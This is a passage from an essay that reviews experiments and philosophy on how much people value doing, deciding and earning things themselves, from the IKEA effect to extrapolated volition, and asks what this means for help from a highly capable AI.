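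In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people, but they also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, many people would want more help with their judgments than one might expect from self-determination theory. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical, and they gave their ratings before they could see how things turned out.

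Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Much of the trouble in these conversations came from an assistant that flattered people or was confidently wrong, and a competent AI would do neither. It might also know a man well enough to write exactly the apology to his wife that he would have written after a week's thought. But both of them could still feel that he hadn't apologized.

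## What people give up to do or decide things themselves

Economists have measured how much money people will turn down for several kinds of control and work. Turning down money to do something yourself is better evidence that you want to do it than telling a researcher so, which doesn't require giving anything up. Some of the amounts are surprisingly high. But they come from very different choices, so each one means little unless we know who was choosing and what they could have had instead.

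### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to a 2012 version of the paper, the participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. They looked briefly at each question and estimated their own or their anonymous partner's chance of getting it right. They then made ten choices, each between $20 if they answered one particular question correctly and $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly.

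Someone who cares only about money will pick whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Suppose Leila thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of being right and her partner has a 45 per cent chance. Betting on herself costs her 5 per cent of $20, or a dollar on average. If she repeatedly does it anyway, she is giving up money for something else she values.

People's own estimates implied that they should bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets, or between $0.62 and $1.19 out of about $8. The figure is a range because a handful of choices seldom shows exactly how much a person would give up, so the researchers estimated the exact amounts in two ways.

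Few people were close to the average, however. On the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule gave up no money to rely on either themselves or their partner. Another 18 paid to rely on themselves, giving up $3.02 on average, and six paid to rely on their partner.

People also seem to have given up less when they could see what they were giving up. In the 2012 version, participants with their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, only 3.6 percentage points more than the estimates implied. Another 22 people, who saw the two questions but made no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Owens and colleagues think that seeing the estimates made people embarrassed to show a preference they still had, but it may also have led some of them to drop the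 preference.

Everyone took the quiz whichever way they bet, so betting on themselves required no extra effort or skill. These people were paying for a payoff that depended on their own answer. This is control, perhaps with some credit, and it is closer to earning than most things economists have priced.

A person might also keep a decision because she expects to make it better than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, removed that reason. Participants could decide about a project themselves or hand the decision to someone else, and they stated the least effort they would require from the other person before handing it over. At that level of effort, the two options should have been equally attractive. The researchers later offered the same participants the same chances of the same payments as lotteries, with no decision attached.

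The large majority of people valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision more highly, by about 17 per cent on average. If deciding had no value of its own, the two lotteries should have been equally attractive as well, so people had evidently been demanding extra money to give up the decision. The decision also affected the other person's pay, so some may have enjoyed being in charge of someone, and an AI's help would not necessarily take that away.

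### Turning down a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), the advisers were computer programs. Participants in London first spent 120 rounds picking one of two colored shapes, trying to work out which shapes won. There was no pattern, so they were right half the time. After that, they saw a new pair each round and could either choose for themselves or leave the choice to a program whose success rate and fee were on the screen.

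A correct choice won £10, so a person's own guess was worth £5 on average. A free program that was right 70 per cent of the time was worth £7, and anyone who wanted the most money should have used it. But the 50 people in the analysis chose for themselves in 47 per cent of the rounds in which the program was worth more than guessing. They made the opposite mistake, using the program when it was worth less than guessing, only 5 per cent of the time.

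On average, the adviser had to be worth £8.15 before people were as likely to use it as not, a premium of £3.15 for choosing themselves. Some of this premium came from overconfidence, since people thought they were right 57 per cent of the time. Correcting for that reduced the premium to £2.50. When the aim was to avoid losing £10 instead of winning it, the premium was £3.53 after the same correction.

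These figures are much larger than what the participants lost. A program had to be £2.50 better before they would hand over the choice, but they lost an average of £0.71 a round by keeping it when a program would have earned them more. The loss was smaller because keeping the choice cost them nothing in half the rounds, and in the other half they handed it over about half the time.

It is odd to give up anything to make a blind guess yourself. Someone who picks a purple hexagon at random shows no skill and deserves no credit if it wins, so control is the only part of earning left. Boredom may explain some of the choices, because people who used the program waited a couple of seconds while it chose. Some may also have doubted the success rates, since they never saw the results.

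Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew they were losing money, because they accurately estimated how often they had made the right choice about delegating. But people chose correctly in about three rounds out of four, and they could have known that rate without knowing which rounds they got wrong.

People may give up far more money to be their own boss than students give up in laboratory experiments. In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, the economist Barton Hamilton (2000) found that the typical American who had run a business for ten years earned 35 per cent less than he would have as an employee. But business owners often understate their income, some stay in business because they hope to get rich, and others may find it hard to go back to being employees.

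Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017) got a clearer estimate by offering applicants for call center jobs different schedules at different wages. The average applicant would give up 20 per cent of the wage to avoid a schedule that the employer could change at short notice, but most would give up nothing to set their own hours instead of working a normal fixed week. They minded the practical problem of having someone else disrupt their evenings much more than they minded not making the timetable themselves. The same person might object strongly to an AI that rearranged her week without asking, but happily let it plan the week if she could rely on the plan.

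People also trade away control. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points out that societies exist because people let employers, governments and others make some decisions in return for security and economic welfare. Its subtitle links the bargain to "inefficacious decision-makers", people who get poor results when they choose for themselves. Compared with a very capable AI, nearly everyone would get poor results.

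### Making things

The best-known estimate of how much more people will pay for something because they made it themselves is 63 per cent. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 students either a plain black IKEA storage box to assemble or the same box already assembled. Each student then bid for their box, the researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the box is worth to them.

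The builders bid $0.78 on average, which is 30 cents, or 63 per cent, more than the $0.48 the others bid. The percentage is very rough because, with so few students, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 2 to 58 cents. Thirty cents is also a tiny sum for the work. If assembling the box took a quarter of an hour, it comes to $1.20 an hour.

In another experiment, people who had just folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it, while others would pay only 5 cents for it. Origami folded by experts drew bids of 27 cents. In a third experiment, pairs of students bid on small Lego sets. Those who had built a set bid twice as much for their own as for their partner's. Among those who built a set and then took it apart, the gap was too small to rule out chance, even though the pieces were the same and they could have rebuilt it in minutes. Effort alone was apparently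 not enough, and people wanted something finished to show for it.

The builders valued what they had made more for having made it, but this may not be an earning premium. The researchers asked another 14 students who had folded cranes what the average student would bid for those cranes. They guessed 21 cents, about the same as the 19 cents they bid themselves. So they seem to have thought their cranes were good, rather than knowingly paying extra for ordinary ones. People who value something because they misjudge its quality may stop when they learn how good it really is.

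*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication (2017)* again found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and traced this to a feeling of ownership. If that feeling is the reason, work is only one way to produce it. A family that has lived for ten years in a house someone gave them probably feels that it is theirs.

None of the students chose to build anything. The experiments measured what people would pay for a box after assembling it, and someone can like a finished bookcase but have hated putting it together. To learn whether people want to do the work, we have to look at what they choose beforehand. Norton and colleagues mention some customers who pay to do it, such as families who build their own teddy bears in a shop and visitors who harvest their own food on farm holidays. But products usually cost less when the customer does the work. Customers expect to pay less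 for furniture in pieces than for the same furniture assembled, and many then pay someone to put it together.

Ashley Whillans and colleagues (2017), in *Buying time promotes happiness*, surveyed more than 6,000 people in four countries and found that 28 per cent regularly paid others to do things they didn't want to do, such as cleaning and cooking. These people were more satisfied with their lives. In a small experiment, working adults felt better on a day when they spent $40 on saving time than on a day when they spent it on a purchase for themselves. So for many household tasks, people will pay to avoid doing the work themselves.

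### Working for no pay

Some of the poorest people anyone has studied gave up the most. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. One was offered paid work carrying out surveys, one received a weekly cash payment of equal value, and one received neither.

Employment improved people's psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did. In an earlier version, Hussam and colleagues (2021) report that the cash alone didn't improve it, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings. When the researchers asked the workers whether they would give up cash and keep working unpaid for a while, 66 per cent were willing.

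Because it included a cash group, this is one of the few experiments to compare something earned with an equal gift. A helper who looked only at the refugees' bank balances would have thought the two groups equally well off. The result gives some reason to doubt that people would be content once an AI had supplied their income.

But the refugees had very little else to do. Formal employment was illegal for them, and they could not move freely to look for informal work nearby, according to a summary of the study by Hussam and colleagues. A job gave them a reason to leave the shelter, people to talk to and a sense that they were useful. Someone who already has a job, a family and hobbies might gain much less from three days of surveying. The benefits were also concentrated among men.

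People who accepted the offer of unpaid work must have wanted it for some reason other than immediate pay. Some may have hoped it would lead to another paid job. Others may have wanted the routine and company, which a choir or a football league might have supplied just as well. To separate these reasons, a study would need another group that received cash and a social activity that was of no use to anybody.

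### Money without work

If people valued earned income much more than gifts, they might work as much as before after receiving a large gift, and perhaps not be much happier. Swedish lottery records provide good evidence because they cover players who differ in little but luck. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winning a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a person's earnings by only about 5.5 per cent of the sample's average wage. The drop began soon after the win and lasted for years.

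Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives. This effect showed no sign of fading, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. The winners had not earned their prizes, yet the money seems to have made their lives better, by their own estimation, for more than a decade.

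The research organization OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in the United States $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. According to results it published in 2024, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labor market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent most of that time on leisure. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. They received $11,400 a year more in payments, so they gave up about 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar.

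The people in both studies had good financial reasons to keep working. In most American cities, $12,000 a year doesn't pay the rent and feed a family, and $140,000 doesn't last a 35-year-old Swede until retirement. Some surely also kept working because they like to earn their living, but neither study shows what they would do if an AI supplied everything money can buy. In both studies, people used at least part of the money to work less.

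The prizes and the monthly payments were lump sums, so they didn't reduce the recipients' control. The two studies are therefore some evidence that people like large gifts when their own choices still make a difference, but they aren't evidence of how people would feel about a top-up that made their choices irrelevant.

### Free food and hard work

Animals sometimes work for food when they could have the same food for free, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. In 1963, Glen Jensen gave rats a dish of free pellets and a bar that delivered identical pellets when pressed. Many rats kept pressing the bar, especially those with more practice. Researchers have since seen similar behavior in pigeons, starlings and several other species.

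Cats are a well-known exception. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2021) offered 17 pet cats food in a puzzle and in an open tray, the cats ate more from the tray. In a study published in 2024, pet dogs were willing to work for some of their food but did not prefer to.

In a 1997 review, Ian Inglis and colleagues found that animals that contrafreeload do it less when they are hungry and when the work is harder. They suggested that the animals are gathering information. Free food may run out, so a starling that isn't very hungry can benefit from finding out what else is around. If so, the bird has a practical reason to work, which would mostly disappear if the free food were certain to last. An animal may also work because it is bored, since a laboratory cage contains little of interest except the bar.

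People, like rats, are inconsistent about effort, which Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola (2018) call the effort paradox. When two options offer the same reward, people usually take the easier one, and they demand more money for harder work. Yet they also climb mountains, do difficult crosswords and value things they struggled to get. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that effort is both a burden and a source of value, sometimes in the same activity. For example, a marathon runner may hate the last six miles and still be glad the race includes them.

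Part of the contradiction may come from when people value the effort. The students who overvalued their boxes had already done the work, and people may overstate what past effort brought them to justify it to themselves. Effort mostly feels bad while it is going on. Louise David and colleagues (2024) combined 170 studies of mentally demanding tasks and found that the more effort people reported, the more frustration and stress they tended to feel. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the crossword addict starts the next day's puzzle already knowing how the effort will feel.

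She also chooses the puzzle and can put it down. Hardly anyone wants a tax return to be difficult. The paradox is weaker if people want effort in a few activities they have chosen for it and want to avoid it nearly everywhere else.

### Handing tasks to AI at work

Surveys of workers fit this pattern fairly well. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether losing it might threaten their job, then rated how much they wanted an AI to do it for them. For 46 per cent of the 844 tasks, the average rating favored automation. The most common reason, given in about 69 per cent of the favorable answers, was to free time for more valuable work.

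Only 17 per cent of tasks in the arts, design and media got a favorable rating. People in these jobs often care about having made the thing themselves, so the claim about earned goods would predict a low figure. We would also expect low ratings from illustrators who think AI companies have taken their work and will soon take their income.

Shao and colleagues also asked how much people should be involved in each task, on a five-point scale from the AI working alone to the task being impossible without a human. In 45 per cent of occupations, the most common answer was the middle one, an equal partnership. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

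That gap is a kind of preference for less help than is possible, but it doesn't show how much pay people would give up for the extra involvement, because nobody had to give up any. Distrust again explains a good part of the gap. Among workers who described their worries, 45 per cent mentioned not trusting AI and 23 per cent feared losing their job. In the 2026 survey by Wheeler and colleagues, which covered everyday tasks, trust likewise mattered much more than worries about a less fulfilling life.

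People can also care which half of a shared task the AI does. A nurse may want to make the diagnosis and leave the paperwork to the AI, while her manager would be equally happy the other way round. If the AI does the paperwork, the nurse keeps nearly everything she values in the job, even if the paperwork makes up half the hours.

### The prices side by side

| Study | Who chose | What they paid for | What they gave up |
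|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Mostly American students | A bet on their own quiz answer | 8–15% of expected earnings on average; most often nothing |
| Bartling and colleagues | Laboratory participants | Keeping a decision about a project | About 17% of its value |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | 50 people in London | Guessing instead of using a program | Up to about £2.50 on a £10 prize; £0.71 a round in practice |
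| Hamilton | Americans with their own business | Ten years of self-employment | About 35% of earnings |
| Mas and Pallais | Applicants for call center jobs | Avoiding a schedule imposed at short notice | 20% of wages; usually nothing to set their own hours |
| Norton and colleagues | 52 American students | A box they had assembled | 30 cents more, or 63% |
| Hussam and colleagues | Rohingya refugees with a job | Going on working for a while | All of their pay, for 66% of them |

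The last column mixes shares of a bet, a wage and a 48-cent box, so averaging the percentages would be meaningless. The large percentages also have the most other explanations. A refugee with nothing to do and a shop owner who hopes to get rich have reasons for working well beyond wanting to earn what they have. The laboratory prices have fewer other explanations, but they are for small decisions. People who will pay a dollar to rely on their own quiz answer may not pay a tenth of their income to rely on their own judgment about a pension.

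All these studies looked for people who might pay for control or work. In everyday life, people usually accept useful things that are free. They accept inheritances, use free maps and borrow books from public libraries, and millions buy lottery tickets every week for a small chance of a fortune they haven't earned. When people do turn down free money, the reason is often mundane. About a fifth of Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, don't claim it, but Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) found that many of them did after the tax authority sent a simpler letter.

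People may even like free things too much. Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely (2007) sold fine truffles for 15 cents and ordinary chocolates for one cent at a stall. Of the customers who bought a chocolate, 73 per cent chose the truffle. When the researchers took a cent off both prices, making the ordinary chocolate free, 69 per cent chose the ordinary one. The truffle still cost 14 cents more than the ordinary chocolate, but most people now gave it up to avoid paying anything.

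## Which of these preferences would survive reflection

A woman who bids extra for a box because she assembled it might stop if she understood why she liked it so much, or she might like it exactly as before. What people would want on reflection depends on which would happen, and this probably differs from one cause of a preference to another.

People don't choose most of the causes of their preferences, and learning about those causes often changes nothing. A man who loves jazz because his father played it at breakfast has no reason to stop when he realizes this. But if he recommends a restaurant for its cooking and then remembers that he hadn't eaten for two days before he went, he has a reason to doubt his recommendation, because it depended on a belief about the food that hunger may have distorted.

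People may also give up a preference because they disapprove of its cause. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. People could give up a preference for earning things for either reason, because it depends on a mistake or because they would rather not act on its cause.

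### Liking what one has suffered for

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, randomly divided 63 college women who had volunteered for discussions about the psychology of sex into three groups. To join the discussions, the first group had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. The second read milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the third read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new discussion group in session. She was actually hearing a recording of three students mumbling and contradicting one another about the sexual behavior of animals. The researchers had made the recording as dull as they could.

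The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average rating was 11.5 after the severe initiation, 10.1 after the mild one and 9.8 after none. With 21 women in each group, the true gap between the severe and mild initiations could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.6 points. Aronson and Mills explained the gap by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A woman who had embarrassed herself to hear something worthless could feel better by deciding that it wasn't worthless. Psychologists call this effort justification.

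Later laboratory results were mixed. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks instead of obscene words and found the effect again. *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974) found that women liked the group members most after a severe initiation but men didn't. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they also received a reward.

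Outside the laboratory, the effect is hard to find. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared two Dutch student organizations. One sent about 200 women to a campsite for a week, where they dug ditches, went short of food and sleep, and stood through roll calls of up to four hours. The other put its 47 newcomers through a much milder initiation. The harsher initiation did not make people like their group more, and newcomers in low spirits liked their group less. The organizations also differed in size, sex and politics, so the comparison is rough.

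Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, they report little support for the idea that hazing increases solidarity. The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) quotes Cimino as saying that more severe hazing was slightly linked to greater solidarity, but that this was "dwarfed" by how much fun the recruits were having.

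The largest test of dissonance theory so far also failed to support one of its predictions. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, describes how 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, but the researchers found no significant difference. This experiment didn't involve hard work, however. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, also count only four successes among 36 multi-site projects, and suspect that some of the others failed because participants were bored.

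Being bullied at a campsite is also a poor model of earning something, because it is humiliating and building a bookcase rarely is. Univers' *Humiliation during student hazing does not create a bond* reports a survey in which severe hazing went with weaker attachment to the group, because of the humiliation.

If effort justification is real, a person who learns about it has good reason to distrust some of her judgments. The women overrated a boring recording, much as the students who folded paper cranes seem to have overrated their cranes. But a climber who knows about effort justification can still care about having climbed. If the effect is weaker than psychologists used to think, reflection has less to correct, so the failed replications slightly support the claim about earned goods.

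### Making the best of having to work

The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that they change to fit what a person can get, without the person noticing. He contrasted this with deliberately trying to want less, as a Stoic does.

People who have always had to work might have come to like it in the same way. Suppose Piotr has carried water from a well every morning for forty years and says he enjoys the walk. He may really enjoy it, or he may have come to accept something he couldn't avoid. Elster suggested that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, necessity can't be what makes them want to do it. We could therefore test Piotr's preference by giving him a tap, and if he never went back to the well, he would have lost nothing he wanted back.

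By this standard, people who play the piano or do crosswords genuinely like effort, since they could watch television instead. Paid work is harder to judge, because almost nobody is free to give it up. The Swedish lottery winners and the Americans who received $1,000 a month worked a little less once they could afford to, which suggests that for some of them the attachment to work was partly adaptive.

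Elster also described the opposite mistake, in which people want something because they can't have it. Once an AI had supplied everything, people might long for hardship the way city dwellers long for farms. So complaints that life had become too easy wouldn't settle the matter either. It would be better evidence if people who could choose hardship chose it and stayed with it.

### Admiring people who try hard

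People also value effort because they think well of those who make it. In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Celniker, Gregory and colleagues report eight studies with 5,502 people on paid work, fitness and charitable fundraising, which found that people treat effort as a sign of moral character. Celniker's *The Valorization of Effort* describes two earlier experiments in which participants rated a worker as more moral when he tried harder. The effect remained after controlling for how productive, competent and warm they thought he was. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* reports the same effect in Germany and Mexico.

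In a talk, Azim Shariff, one of Celniker's coauthors, described a medical scribe whose job is taken over by software. The scribe is allowed to go home on full pay but keeps coming in to do work that no longer adds anything. People thought he was less competent for staying, but warmer and more moral.

This admiration is reasonable if effort shows who can be relied on. *See me, judge me, pay me*, by Fischer, Masak and colleagues, reports that people find someone who works hard a more attractive partner to cooperate with. A neighbor who works hard on a pointless report may well also help you move house. But this gives people a reason to be seen making an effort, which is different from a reason to value what the effort earns.

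Whether the preference survives also depends on what other people think. If the scribe's neighbors would think less of him for going home, he has a reason to stay, and understanding their psychology doesn't remove it. If they all came to see the work as useless, the reason would mostly disappear. Social pressure may slow this change. In 12 studies with 1,957 people, summarized by Lewis (2026) in *Inside the Mind*, Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht found that norms encourage people to make more effort but not less. Extrapolated volition allows for people's influence on one another, so it could include a change in opinion that the scribe can't bring about alone.

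### Habits from a poorer world

For nearly all of history, people who disliked effort were more likely to go hungry. Parents therefore had good reason to raise hardworking children, and evolution may have favored people who found some satisfaction in work. If an AI made the work unnecessary, the original reason for that satisfaction might no longer apply.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss the similar case of a sweet tooth, which helped people survive when food was scarce but leads to obesity and diabetes where chocolate bars are always within reach. They add that evolution favors whatever spreads our genes, which often isn't what makes our lives go well.

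A craving for cake is not a reliable sign that your body needs it, but you still have a reason to eat the cake, because it tastes good. Likewise, an old habit of working is a bad guide to whether the work is needed. A retired farmer who gets up at five to check on cows he sold last year is making a mistake. Getting up at five to grow prize leeks makes sense even though he could buy them at a shop, because he likes growing them and will still like it after he learns why.

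### Less medicine and fewer machines

Even a preference with a respectable cause may be just an attachment to how things are now. Status quo bias seemed to explain many of the answers about the experience machine, and it might also explain why people want an AI to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount is the best.

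In symbols, let *V(h)* be how well life goes with an amount of help *h*. Someone who rejects both a little more and a little less than today's amount, *h₀*, believes that

*V(h₀ + d) < V(h₀)* and *V(h₀ − d) < V(h₀)*

for small *d*. That makes today's amount a local peak. Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present were one.

The preference for less help holds up badly on reflection when the help is medical. Almost nobody would want hospitals to give up anesthetics so that patients could earn their recovery through courage, and few people would give up their washing machines. Someone who said in 1900 that medicine had gone far enough would have been wrong, because antibiotics were still to come. Anyone who now thinks an AI should leave cancer to human researchers, so that people can earn the cure, needs to explain why today is a better time to stop than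 1900 was.

Some people pass the reversal test. As Bostrom and Ord note, Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome a change that gave them less. A walker who wishes fewer phones had maps would pass for the same reason.

The test is also less informative about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that *V(h) = 10h − h²*, where *h* is the level of help, 1 today and 10 at full provision.

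| Amount of help | 0 | 1 (today) | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well life goes | 0 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 0 |

Somebody with this curve wants much more help than she has now, but would rather stay as she is than have everything done for her. She isn't biased toward the status quo, because her favorite amount is far from it. The test doesn't count against Yudkowsky's guess about emergency aid either, because no one now has an AI that stops every plague. It does count against people who want an AI to change nothing, but it can't show where between 1 and 10 the peak lies.

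### Costs, risks and attachment

People can answer the reversal test by pointing to the disruption that change causes. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system, which the United States might reasonably decline to adopt even if it is better. Similarly, an AI that took over mathematics in a week would make obsolete the skills that thousands of people had spent twenty years acquiring. But this disruption happens once, while a cure keeps saving lives for as long as the disease would have existed. Someone worried about disruption should usually want the same amount of help in the end, introduced more gradually.

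Risk is a stronger reason to decline some kinds of help than others. Even with a trustworthy AI, people could be wrong about what they would miss, which is a reason to delay help that can't be undone, such as proving a theorem. People could also underestimate what they would gain. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no way to foresee literature, music or jokes. People who have always had chores may be equally bad at imagining what they would do without them.

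Attachment to what exists also need not be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord allow that students who kept the mug they were given may have grown fond of it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. That could justify keeping a village bakery where people work by hand, but not keeping a disease such as tuberculosis. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to answer the reversal test, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

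Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with most of these replies at once. In their story, a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison begins to clear, so they are about to become cleverer than they have ever been. Nobody would add more poison to prevent that increase. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been worth having without the poison.

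The same story can be told about help from an AI. Suppose a new infection doubles the amount of illness, and an AI supplies treatments that bring it back down to the old level. When the infection dies out, the treatments keep working against older diseases, and people become healthier than before. Hardly anyone would then ask the AI to stop, and those who wouldn't would find it hard to explain why they shouldn't accept the same treatments today.

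Now suppose the infection makes mathematicians so tired that they prove half as many theorems as they used to, and the AI proves the other half. When they recover, many might well ask the AI to stop. This would be consistent, because they had accepted its proofs as a substitute for ones they could no longer find. An engineer who only uses the theorems would want the AI to carry on. Nobody has surveyed people about either scenario, so these answers are guesses, but they suggest that the wish to discover things oneself can pass a test that the wish to limit medicine fails.

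### Work that people enjoy and want to leave

Reflection could also make people value effort more. In 1989, the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre reported a study of 78 working adults who carried pagers for a week and wrote down what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager went off. The researchers defined flow as moments when both the challenge and the person's skill were high. People were in flow about 54 per cent of the time at work and 18 per cent in leisure, and they felt more alert, creative and satisfied when they were in it. Yet they wished more often at work than in leisure that they were doing something else.

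If people feel better during difficult activities but keep wanting to stop, their present choices may underrate effort. A fully informed person would remember how an evening of playing the cello felt, and might choose it over resting on the sofa more often. She might even want an AI to leave some useful job for her to do, knowing that she wouldn't use the time saved to play the cello.

But a much larger study points the other way. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) used more than a million responses from a British phone app and found that people were less happy during paid work than during any of 39 other activities except being ill in bed. Engagement and happiness are different, so both findings could be right. Someone can concentrate hard on a spreadsheet all afternoon and be glad when it ends. People also usually work because they have to, and may want to stop for that reason even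 when the task suits them.

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre found that most of what they measured depended more on flow than on whether the person was working. Reflection might therefore strengthen people's taste for difficult activities but not for jobs. However, people with unlimited leisure might not seek out difficulty, since they already pass up most of the many chances leisure gives them.

### An adviser who knows everything

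So far, reflection has meant correcting one mistake at a time. Philosophers have also tried to define what is good for a person by imagining them with all the relevant information. The best-known version is Peter Railton's, from 1986. In his example, Lonnie is traveling, feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

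Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, considers what he would want for Lonnie in Lonnie's position, so he needn't be thirsty himself. This matters for goods that have to be earned, such as discovery. A mathematician who knew everything would already know every proof, so she couldn't want to discover one. If we asked what she wanted for herself, discovery would seem worthless. As an adviser, she could still want her ignorant self to have the pleasure of looking for proofs.

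Other philosophers doubt that anyone could do the adviser's job. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some lives include not knowing about the alternatives. A person who grew up Amish and never seriously considered living otherwise has an experience that somebody familiar with a thousand ways of life can't reproduce. Similarly, part of the experience of spending three years searching for a proof is not knowing whether you will find it, so an adviser who knows how every search ends can't have that experience.

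Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information would change a person's character, and that the changed person's opinion might then have no special authority over the original person. David Velleman had argued in 1988 that full information doesn't determine a single reaction, because the same facts move people differently depending on how they are presented. A life of plenty sounds delightful if the description dwells on its long lunches, but it might put you off if the description dwells on its unfinished cello lessons.

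Yudkowsky's own account has similar difficulties. He says that if Fred comes from people who have never heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could specify one, and that different possible Freds would probably specify different AIs. He calls the gap between a person and their extrapolated wishes "distance", and measures it by how hard the wishes would be to explain. Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wishes after an explanation if the distance were short, but would find them incomprehensible if it were long.

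These objections are strongest against claims about what people very different from us would want, such as the claim that a vastly wiser humanity would choose a life of struggle. They are weaker against the corrections made above. A student can learn that her paper crane is ordinary without becoming a different person, and Piotr can try the tap. People also already compare very different lives with some success. A woman who was poor at 20 and rich at 50 may misremember much of her past, but most of us would still listen to her views on money.

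### Wisdom that nobody worked for

Extrapolating people's preferences raises a puzzle specific to this question. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as an approximation of what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and looked at your opinions after fifty more years of growing up. Suppose an AI does this for Mei and reports that, on reflection, she values what she earns far more than what she receives. The real Mei has done none of the thinking, which may have taken her simulated self decades, so she has received this insight rather than earned it.

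The report could still be true, just as a doctor who has never exercised can be right that exercise is good for you. But the idealized Mei may be a biased judge, since she got much of her knowledge without effort and may have come to think that this is a good way to get things. If the simulation made her study for every fact, she might be biased the other way, to justify the effort to herself. So the answer could depend partly on the choice of procedure.

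It also limits what an AI should do with the answer. If Mei wants to work out for herself how to live, telling her the conclusion takes away some of what she wanted. As Yudkowsky put it, "We should invent our own philosophies". An AI could act on its estimate of Mei's wishes and let her reach her own view of them. Her view might differ from the AI's, and Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter.

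### From most to least robust

Nobody has observed people after this much reflection, so the order below is a judgment.

1. The wish to do certain things oneself, such as climbing or playing music, looks the most robust. People do them when they are free not to, they needn't believe anything false about the result, and a gift can't replace them. The pager study suggests that better-informed people might want more of them.
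2. The wish to make the main decisions in one's own life should also last. It doesn't depend on thinking that one always chooses best. The wish to make small decisions is weaker, because overconfidence explains part of what people pay to make them.
3. The wish to be the first to discover something can pass the double reversal test, but only some people have it. Part of it comes from career and reputation, and others bear the cost if an answer arrives late.
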